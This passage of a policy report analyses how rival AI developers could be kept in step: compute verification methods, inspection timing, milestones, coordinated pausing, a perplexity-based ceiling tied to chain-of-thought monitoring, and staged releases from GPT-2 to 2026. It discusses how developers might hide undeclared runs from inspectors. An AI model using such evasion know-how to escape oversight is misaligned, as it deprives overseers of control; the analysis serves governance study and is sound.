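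### Which methods are ready?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, network taps that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete layer would cover both declared and undeclared work by itself, so if one layer failed, the others would still work.

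Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods and sort them by whose cooperation they require. A government can use satellite and heat imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence without the other side's permission. It needs consent to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining two methods, tracking chips' locations and having chips report automatically, also require agreement on how manufacturers build the chips.

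| Method | Readiness, as the surveys judge it |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Simple, with precedents; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | In use for other purposes; outsiders find its claims hard to check |
| Satellite images, customs and financial records | In use for other purposes |
| Visits to data centres, chip factories and developers | Expertise exists, but inspectors need standards to apply |
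| Energy monitoring and other sensors | Meters exist, but little work connects their readings to training runs |
| Network taps | Suitable devices and methods of analysis still need development |
| Location tracking, reporting and security on chips | More hardware research needed; many chips in use lack the features |

Scher and Thiergart similarly think governments with enough political will could probably verify many agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon. The vast majority of the mechanisms they examine need years of research, but greater physical access can often replace missing technology, and inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to locate chips.

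The three surveys agree that methods relying on people and site visits will be available before secure hardware, but their findings are not independent. Wasil and colleagues thank Mauricio Baker for several suggestions, and Scher and Thiergart draw on his then unpublished work. All three surveys rely on literature and conversations with experts rather than trials against a developer trying to cheat. If a registry opened tomorrow, inspectors would have to rely mainly on site visits, meters and interviews.

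### An evaluator inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could do much of this checking without new hardware, if the company gives them the access it has promised. Wasil and colleagues consider a similar form of continuous monitoring, in which inspectors are always present at a facility.

Before Heron's run, an evaluator at Northgate could compare the registration notice with the company's budget and chip reservation. Once training started, the evaluator could check the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, to see whether 100,000 chips were working on Heron and what the rest were doing. The training logs would show the model's errors falling as it learned, and the checkpoint dates would show how fast training was progressing. At the end, the evaluator could trace any unexplained chip-hours to the team that used them and ask that team about them.

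An evaluator who works in the building also hears about things that meters don't record, such as engineers discussing their next project, managers asking for more chips, or somebody mentioning a second site. Wasil and colleagues warn that developers can change or hide software quickly, which makes violations hard to detect in an occasional inspection. An evaluator who is there every week has a better chance of noticing that the records changed the day before the inspectors came.

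All this is useful to Southmere only if it hears the result. The evaluator would need the right to tell the other parties about a discrepancy without Northgate's approval, and Southmere would need reason to believe that the evaluator was independent. The message could be as short as "The run matches its notice", which is enough for a rival to act on without revealing any of Northgate's methods.

### When the run ends before the first inspection

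If inspectors visit Northgate on day 0 and every 30 days after that, they make four more visits during Heron's 145-day run. If Northgate had ten times as many chips and kept them all at 40% utilisation, which would be harder with so many, it would finish the same run in about two weeks, about 15 days before the visit on day 30.

| The same run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
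| Length | 145 days | 14.5 days |
| Monthly visits while it is under way | 4 | 0 |
| Time to complete each quarter of the run | 36 days | 3.6 days |
| Computation possible between monthly visits | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The other parties would still discover a violation within a month, which is soon enough to satisfy the deterrence condition with Northgate's payoffs. But a million chips could complete two runs the size of Heron in the 30 days between visits, so by the time the violation was discovered, Northgate would have the finished model and perhaps a decisive lead.

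Inspectors therefore need to time their checks by progress through the run as well as by the calendar. One rule would be to check after every quarter of the planned computation. Another would be to set the interval according to the site's capacity, so that the developer could never perform more than, say, 10²⁶ FLOP between checks. A site with 100,000 chips would then need a visit every 29 days, and a site with a million chips would need one every three days. A travelling team could not visit that often, so a very large site would need resident evaluators or instruments that report automatically.

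Checks must still be scheduled by date as well, because the developer reports its own progress. If Northgate claimed that its run had stalled at 20%, a check due at 25% would never happen. Regular visits would show whether the chips were really idle.

Advance notice also matters more when runs are shorter. With a million chips, training takes half as long as the 30 days between notice and start, so the baseline inspection may be the only one the parties can be sure of completing before the model exists.

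### Runs that nobody declared

Everything so far concerns a run that the developer has declared. Baker and colleagues divide the work of verification into four tasks, and a registry helps much more with the first two:

- Confirm that the developer did what it declared.
- Confirm that what it declared complies with the rules.
- Confirm that declared data centres did no large undeclared work.
- Confirm that there are no undeclared data centres or large collections of chips.

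Inspectors cannot tell from a missing registry entry whether there is no run or the developer did not declare it. To find undeclared work at a known site, they have to account for all its chips, including those that no notice mentions. Finding an undeclared site requires information from outside the registry.

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than looking for hidden buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so authorities could start tracking them at the factory or from an initial count, then check that they stay where their owners declared them. Wasil and colleagues would combine several imperfect methods so that one covers the gaps in another. For example, customs records might show more chips entering a region than its declared sites could use, and satellite images or a whistleblower could then help locate them.

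A developer that intends to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but find an undeclared site only 20% of the time, the chance of detecting such a developer is roughly 20%. With Northgate's payoffs, deterrence required a 50% chance of detection within the breakout time. Raising the 90% to 99% would not deter a developer with an undeclared site.

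Registration does help indirectly. An engineer who knows that Northgate has filed a notice only for Heron can recognise any other large run as a violation without judging whether it is dangerous. Because the missing notice is itself a breach, accusers would have to show only that a large run took place without prior notice. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that an agreement can define refusals to cooperate with inspectors as violations, even if nobody has proved the reason for them.

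### Computation outside pre-training

A notice that covers only pre-training leaves out a growing part of what makes a model capable. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that most frontier AI rules are based on the assumption that developers make progress mainly by pre-training on more data with more computation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, owe much of their ability to post-training and to inference, the computation a finished model uses when it runs. Two models with the same pre-training could therefore differ widely in ability.

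Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pre-training was reaching its limits. The objection holds even if larger pre-training runs keep improving models, because a rule that counts only pre-training will underestimate any model that gains substantially from later stages.

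Inference is harder to regulate by registration than training because it has no natural start or end. A developer may use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and to help design its next model in the afternoon. An inspector who confirms that no large training run took place at a site still does not know how the developer used its existing models there.

Registration is easiest when a frontier run needs one enormous site, but Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let several smaller groups of chips, perhaps 5,000 each, contribute to a single large run. Inspectors might then have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Better chips and algorithms have a similar effect over time, because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year and more organisations can afford that computation.

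The simplest way to address the gap after pre-training is to count more of the computation. McKernon and colleagues would have developers report the computation used in training, retraining and post-training, and a notice could include planned figures for each. Baker and colleagues go further and would account for all large-scale use of AI chips, including inference. Northgate would then have to explain every block of chip-hours, whatever it called the work.

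Scher and Thiergart also suggest physically limiting what a cluster can do. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions need to send out very little. If engineers connected chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside, the site could serve customers efficiently but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit would not restrict inference, however, so Northgate could still use Heron there to help develop its successor.

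Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed level of computation or capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI development while others prepare defences, and they mention limits on chip production as a costly way to gain more time.

Caputo would rely less on a single threshold, and recommends more transparency and closer attention to data, inference and new algorithms. Developers might then have to give notice when they expected a large gain in ability, even from a modest amount of computation. This would be harder for inspectors to check than the number of chips, because expected ability is a forecast and scientists still disagree about how to measure it. Wider rules would also cover more companies, and each reduction in the threshold brings in more developers that have no part in the race. Caputo warns that regulators could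 end up with rules that are either ineffective or overbearing.

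## How could shared milestones keep competitors in step?

Even if inspectors could confirm that developers were keeping their promises, developers would still have to agree on what to promise. One option is a set of shared milestones, which are points in capability, computation or time at which each developer must stop, report or pass a check. No developer may go beyond a milestone without meeting its conditions, so competitors should stay closer together than in an open race.

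The distance between competitors affects what each gains from restraint. A developer far behind may conclude that working carefully guarantees it will lose, while a developer far ahead gives up the most when everybody waits. If two developers are level, one small step taken in secret could decide which one wins.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race in pairs. Each player ran a technology company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps at the end won 100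 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback that wiped out a player's earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equaled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A race lasted nine rounds on average. Two players who always chose Safe would each earn 9 units from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59 in total. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. The Safe players would therefore earn more once the cap exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%.

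| Risk cap | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

*Average earnings of the player named first, in units.*

With only these fixed strategies, the 10% group was in a deadlock and the other two were in stag hunts, but players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win by half a step. With a 60% cap, that choice carried a setback risk of under 7% and earned about 103 units on average instead of 59. Keeping the players close did not make this race safe, because even the smallest lead won the whole prize.

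Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, and that a player's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The rate was 64% in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in models that account for nationality, age and sex.

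The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. But the link is weaker, and narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level, in a model that gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of choosing Unsafe. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the model also includes the player's first choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The researchers found both results by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

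The experiment did not include pauses, inspectors or milestones, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. The experiment's best support for shared milestones is its finding about how players responded to their rival's last move. If Unsafe play provokes more Unsafe play, a rule that makes restraint visible could prevent some of it, whoever is ahead.

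*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the same race. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, GPT-5-nano 17%, two Claude models 22% and 33%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average at 54%, but about half of its move sequences fitted none of the common patterns.

Models did not react consistently to their position in the race either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described an executive who was very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly in 97% of test answers but worked out how a move changed the state of the race in only 22%. Simulated races between language models are therefore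 poor evidence of how AI companies would respond to a milestone.

### Pausing together after a failed test

In the coordinated pausing scheme of Alaga and Schuett, the milestone is a dangerous capability. It works in five steps:

- Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
- A developer whose model fails stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
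- Other developers receive notice and do the same with their own similar models.
- The first developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
- Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to stop and restart the work.

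| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Public pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | Outside auditors | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | Each developer's contract with the auditor | The auditor |
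| Legal requirement | Outside auditors | A law and a regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing could start at once, but it does little to keep competitors together. Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed. A contract would bind developers more firmly, though one might decide that continuing is worth the penalty. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. But all the main competitors would have to trust the same auditor with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars.

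The effect of a pause on the gap between developers depends on which models count as "similar", which Alaga and Schuett leave open. If Southmere's best model is too weak to count, Southmere can keep training while Northgate waits. A broader definition would stop both developers and preserve the gap, but it would also stop work on many models that pose no comparable danger.

### Limiting how developers use their chips and models

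The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers four options for US regulation. The group, which forecasts AI progress, drew them up in about a week and calls them tentative.

- **A temporary pause.** Developers stop improving frontier models. One way to enforce this is to make them spend all their computation on serving outside customers.
- **Fixed shares of computation.** Developers spend at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
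- **Older models for AI research.** Developers may use a model to help with AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger from each developer's work, and the developer must stay below a maximum, for example a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

The group would start with the pause, which is the simplest, then move to either fixed shares or the rule on older models. It considers the risk limit the best in principle but the hardest to run well.

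Each of these options would affect the leader differently. Fixed shares preserve a hardware advantage. If Northgate has 100,000 chips and Southmere has 50,000, Northgate keeps 5,000 for capability work and Southmere keeps 2,500. The rule on older models preserves a lead in time because each developer's nine months start when its own model is finished. A risk limit could change the order of the race, since it might stop a careless leader but let a laggard with better safeguards continue.

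The AI Futures Project also notes that fixed shares add most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time would be more valuable later, when the danger is greater and better models could help with safety research. A risk limit could slow work at that stage, but it depends on assessors' judgements, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse.

US rules of this kind would not directly slow Chinese developers. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. It suggests using that time and speeding up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Domestic milestones could therefore keep American companies in step for perhaps a year before competition with China again determined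 their pace.

### A common ceiling measured by perplexity

Jakub Pachocki proposed holding every developer to the same ceiling in "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post on OpenAI's site dated 22 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he wants common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would stay below these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone.

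Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p across the document, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the correct tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that number, here 2.8, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

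OpenAI tested its models on internal company code that it had kept out of their training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports what Pachocki associates with the earlier levels, and The Vanguard USA covers the later ones. The middle columns below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for this measure.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki links to this level |
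|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, as a forecast |

Perplexity has a practical advantage as a milestone because developers already track it throughout pre-training. An evaluator could test Heron's checkpoints and see the model approaching the ceiling. Tests for dangerous abilities are less reliable before post-training.

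However, the same log-perplexity can mean different things at different companies. Pachocki concedes that developers use different training data and test sets, and Hindustan Times adds that they also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has 0.64 and appears to have passed the entire range in which OpenAI expects the next transformative abilities to emerge. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The parties would still need a shared test set that no developer could train on, and probably an outside auditor to keep it secret.

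Pachocki concedes three other weaknesses, according to The Vanguard USA. A model's perplexity does not directly show which tasks it can do. Letting a model reason at length before it answers makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach. The effect of longer reasoning is the most serious problem for a ceiling, because a developer could stop pre-training at the limit and still make its model more capable through post-training and inference. That is presumably why the proposal also refers to "other measurements", but a ceiling based on several measurements is harder to agree on.

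Pachocki describes the condition for lifting the ceiling in less detail than the measure. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date.

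Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", as NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity'* (2026) reports. He also linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September. None of the early coverage mentions another developer accepting the ceiling. Publishing the figures has still put OpenAI at a small disadvantage because, by Pachocki's own account, they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

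### What happens to a four-month lead

Suppose one developer, Northgate, reaches an agreed capability level on 1 March and another, Southmere, reaches it on 1 July. Each then has to wait before training a more capable model. Under a common gate, all developers can start on the same date, once a shared safety condition is met. Under separate waits, each developer's wait begins when it reaches the level.

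| Rule | Northgate starts the next stage | Southmere starts the next stage | Northgate's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 March | 1 July | 4 months |
| Separate waits of 90 days | 30 May | 29 September | 4 months |
| Common gate opening on 1 May | 1 May | 1 July | 2 months |
| Common gate opening on 1 August | 1 August | 1 August | None |

If Northgate reaches a common gate first, its lead shrinks by a month for every month it waits before Southmere arrives. Separate waits of equal length would delay both and leave the lead unchanged. Pachocki's ceiling would work like a common gate because it would lift only after progress in safety, regardless of who reached it first.

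The table covers only starting dates. If Northgate and Southmere may use their finished models for research while they wait for the August gate, Northgate gets five months of help designing its next model and Southmere gets one. The gate removes Northgate's lead only if internal use must wait too.

Even a leader that takes the danger seriously has reason to refuse a shared milestone that would shrink its lead. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of winning the race with a four-month lead, 65% with a two-month lead and 50% with none. If nobody waits, the risk of a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing is r, and waiting reduces that risk to 5%. Ignoring any losses from delay, the developer gains from a rule when 0.95 times its chance of winning under that rule exceeds 0.8 × (1 − r).

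- With separate waits, Northgate gains if r is above 5%.
- With the May gate, it gains if r is above 23%.
- With the August gate, it gains only if r is above 41%.

Southmere gains from the August gate whatever the risk, because the gate raises its chance of winning from 20% to 50%. A leader most easily accepts the rule that helps a laggard least. Southmere would also have more reason to cheat under a scheme of separate waits, since it could catch up by skipping its 90 days.

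The conflict is smaller if the developers agree before they know who will be ahead. Suppose Northgate thinks it is equally likely to arrive first or second. Its average chance of winning is then 50% with or without the August gate, so it gains from joining if r is above 5%. Companies that expect to trade places may see a common gate as insurance. That case is harder to make to the United States while it leads China by several months, because the American government already knows that it would be the one giving up a lead.

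The leader will also ask who controls the gate. In the contract version of coordinated pausing, the developers decide together when to resume, so Southmere could withhold its agreement until July. Alaga and Schuett notice a similar danger when several auditors can each trigger a pause, because a developer that is behind might want one to catch up. An independent auditor with a published test would protect Northgate better than a vote among its rivals. A time limit would also help, because Northgate would know the longest delay it could face.

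### Dividing the agreement into small steps

Once a shared milestone has brought competitors level, a small secret advance could be enough to win. The parties can reduce this danger by placing the next milestone close to the last one. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that two parties who do not trust each other with one large exchange can divide it into a series of small ones, so that each risks little at a time and would lose the remaining exchanges by cheating.

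With the monthly payoffs used earlier, a developer gains an extra 6 units for each month it cheats unnoticed and loses 6 for each month of open racing that follows. Suppose an agreement lasts a year and cheating is discovered at the end of the step in which it happens.

| How the year is divided | Gain from cheating throughout the first step | Loss in the rest of the year |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 12 months | 72 | 0 |
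| Two steps of 6 months | 36 | 36 |
| Four steps of 3 months | 18 | 54 |
| Twelve steps of 1 month | 6 | 66 |

Laboratory evidence supports this. The students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment cooperated more as the rounds became shorter, although shorter rounds also let them react faster. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), Ye, Zheng and colleagues studied groups that earned a reward only if every member contributed. Groups whose required contribution rose slowly coordinated better at the highest level than groups that started there or jumped to it after a few easy rounds. This was a coordination game, so it shows how small steps can build trust but not whether they stop someone who would gain by cheating a cooperative partner.

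The AI Futures Project proposes a similar approach to published safety research. It would first require developers to devote about 5% of their computation to this research, adjust the rules until the work advanced safety without advancing capabilities too much, and then raise the share to perhaps 25%. It also suggests that companies could take turns reducing risk if they all trusted the same risk assessments, but calls this very fragile because a single defection could send everyone back to racing.

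An agreement could move a ceiling on model performance in small steps, from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to 0.75 and then to 0.74, with a check each time. But equal steps in prediction won't necessarily bring equal steps in ability. Each step also needs its own tests, and if testing takes a month, monthly milestones would leave developers no time for anything else.

### The last-step problem

In the twelve-step agreement, a developer that cheats in the final month gains 6 units and loses nothing, because there is no later cooperation to protect. Both developers can foresee this, so each expects the other to cheat in month twelve. Holding back in month eleven then can't preserve cooperation, so they cheat in that month too, and the same reasoning leads back to the first month. Small steps reduce the gain from each violation, but there is still a final step. The problem is worse in a winner-takes-all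 race, where the final step may be worth more than all the others together.

People don't always follow this logic. The students in Friedman and Oprea's continuous games knew when the game would end but kept cooperating until the last few seconds, though they didn't have to fear the other player gaining a lasting advantage.

Uncertainty about when the race will end also helps sustain restraint. If each month has a 20% chance of being the last, a developer can expect four more months after this one, so cheating now gains 6 units and loses 24. Restraint holds as long as the monthly chance is no higher than 50%. If cheating for one month also secured a prize worth another 100 units, the chance would have to stay below about 5%, and the race would have to be expected to last more than 18 months. However, developers are likely to notice when the end is near. A public scale such as Pachocki's could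 make this easier, because it shows publicly where OpenAI expects the next transformative abilities.

The parties could instead make winning worth less by splitting the prize. In the online race with a 60% cap, a single Unsafe choice against a player who always chose Safe raised average earnings by 44 units. The gain would have been only about 7 units if the winner had received 60 units of the prize and the loser 40. A promise to share the benefits of advanced AI could similarly reduce developers' incentive to defect, but only if they believed that the winner would still honour it after gaining a decisive advantage.

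Developers may also be least willing to take the final step alone. If the danger grows with capability, cheating near the end could do the cheat more harm than good. Developers would then not expect rivals to cheat at the last step, an expectation that would otherwise give them a reason to cheat earlier. This works only if developers believe in the danger and expect it to affect the winner too. A developer that thinks it has solved the safety problem, rightly or wrongly, will still be tempted to cheat.

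If an international agreement collapses near the end, the pause could make the race that follows faster. The AI Futures Project warns that chips kept out of capability work during a slowdown would all become available at once when the slowdown ended. In an earlier plan, it proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this problem. If rivals were willing to carry out the threat, a developer would have less reason to take the last step, because it would risk losing the chips it needed to finish.

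## What does staged deployment add, and what has it done so far?

Milestones limit when a developer may build a stronger model, while staged deployment limits who may use the model once it exists, and for what. Supporters of staged deployment claim four benefits: time for checks, skipped stages that the public can see, a smaller prize for finishing first, and early warning. A developer can secure most of these alone, but the smaller prize, which most weakens the motive for racing, requires a schedule that competitors share.

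### What a developer can do alone, and what it can't

If Northgate opens Heron to outside testers on day 235 and to its first customers on day 265, the testers have 30 days to look for dangerous capabilities while few people can exploit them. Northgate can do this regardless of what Southmere does. The time is useful only if a bad result stops the next stage. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must delay deployment or development until specified safeguards are in place.

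A published schedule also exposes a skipped stage. If Northgate promises 30 days of restricted access and opens Heron to everyone after ten, its customers and competitors will notice at once. This works even if only one company makes a public promise. But exposure does Northgate little harm unless somebody responds, and Southmere can't respond by withdrawing its own promised stages if it never promised any.

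How much a company earns from a new frontier model depends on what its competitors do. Suppose the model earns $100 million a month while only one company offers it, and $40 million a month once a rival has an equally good one. Suppose also that one company, Northgate, finishes its model four months before its rival, Southmere.

| Release rule | Northgate's months alone on the market | Extra income from finishing first |
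|---|---|---|
| Both release at once | 4 | $240 million |
| Northgate alone waits three months | 1 | $60 million |
| Each waits three months after finishing | 4 | $240 million |
| Neither releases until both are ready | 0 | None |

If every company delays release by the same amount, the reward for finishing first stays as large as before. A company that delays alone reduces the reward only for itself. Only a common release date makes finishing first less valuable for whichever company does it, and even then that company may have been using its model privately before release.

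A limited release can also warn people, again without a shared schedule. When a developer announces that a model can break into software and gives it to selected security teams first, those teams can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Rivals learn that the capability is achievable, which may make them more careful or more eager.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early trial of staged release involved GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the largest one because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

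| Stage | Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 February | 124 million |
| 2 | May | 355 million |
| 3 | 20 August | 774 million |
| 4 | 5 November | 1.5 billion |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account by Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, presents the gaps between stages as time to analyse risks and benefits while the models grew. OpenAI used those gaps for research. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version before it, while the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output. By November,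 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

On 22 August, two days after the third stage, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of the full-size, 1.5-billion-parameter model. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI released its own version in the final stage, 75 days later, and in the meantime anyone could download a similar model.

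Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news, and Hugging Face took a similar approach. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most of them kept their copies private. However, Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, in full in September. No developer had promised OpenAI to hold back, and one full release was enough to end its exclusive control of a model that size. OpenAI was aware of this risk and, when it explained its May release, listed the likelihood of replication by others among the factors it had considered.

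Two graduates could not copy a frontier model today because the computation costs too much, but several large companies could build a comparable one within months. The method of staging has also changed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size and published the parameters at each stage, so it could never take a version back. With GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and admitted users gradually. A developer that works this way can restrict access after a bad result or withdraw the model entirely.

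### Four cases from 2026

The frontier releases of 2026 used this second method. Companies decided on most of the stages, and the US government imposed some.

| Model | Stages | Who decided | What rivals released around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted access; Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June | Anthropic | Meta's Muse Spark, 8 April |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release, suspension for several weeks, restored access | US government | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which officials also restricted |
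| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations from 3 September, with paying users to follow within days | OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted access from 30 September | Google | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |

Mythos had the longest restricted stage of the four. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding it back for those four months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post by a software developer. Anthropic wants credit for the sacrifice, but its estimate is consistent with the arithmetic for a developer that waits alone. Meta released Muse Spark in the meantime, as Axios reported in April. The restriction was also imperfect, since an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced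 it, according to Tech Trenches.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply abroad. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had found capabilities like those behind the Anthropic suspension. This is the closest thing to a shared schedule in 2026, since two competitors faced similar barriers for similar reasons. But Nolan describes the process as having few rules and little transparency. A developer can't factor a barrier into its plans if it doesn't know which capability will trigger it or how long it will last. The intervention therefore gave neither company much reason to expect that the next rival would be treated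 the same way.

Astra's stages were short. OpenAI promised in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers would get access "over the coming days" after the first organisations. The restriction on Astra's cyber capabilities was more lasting. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would keep the full capabilities for a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A developer can thus stage a dangerous ability separately from the rest of a model. It gives up much less revenue than it would by delaying the whole model, and rivals have less reason to fear or welcome the delay.

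Google first released Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is not a strong source, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two new models in the same weeks, then paused the general release of further frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Parekh's *AI* (2026) lists that pause among the company's voluntary steps.

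In 2026, staging allowed time for checks and gave defenders some warning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had no binding common timetable, so any of them could shorten a stage without breaking a promise to the others, or sell new models while another held back. OpenAI has since asked for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over testing don't lose out to faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

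### The model is already at work inside the company

All these stages concern people outside the developer. Northgate's staff start using Heron on day 205, and the public gets it on day 295. If a regulator tried to slow the race by adding 90 days to the public stages, Northgate's staff and a few outsiders would have Heron to themselves for 180 days instead of 90. The chips that would have served customers would also be free for research. Longer public staging could therefore increase a leader's private advantage. The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause takes the opposite approach and would make developers use their computation to serve outside customers.

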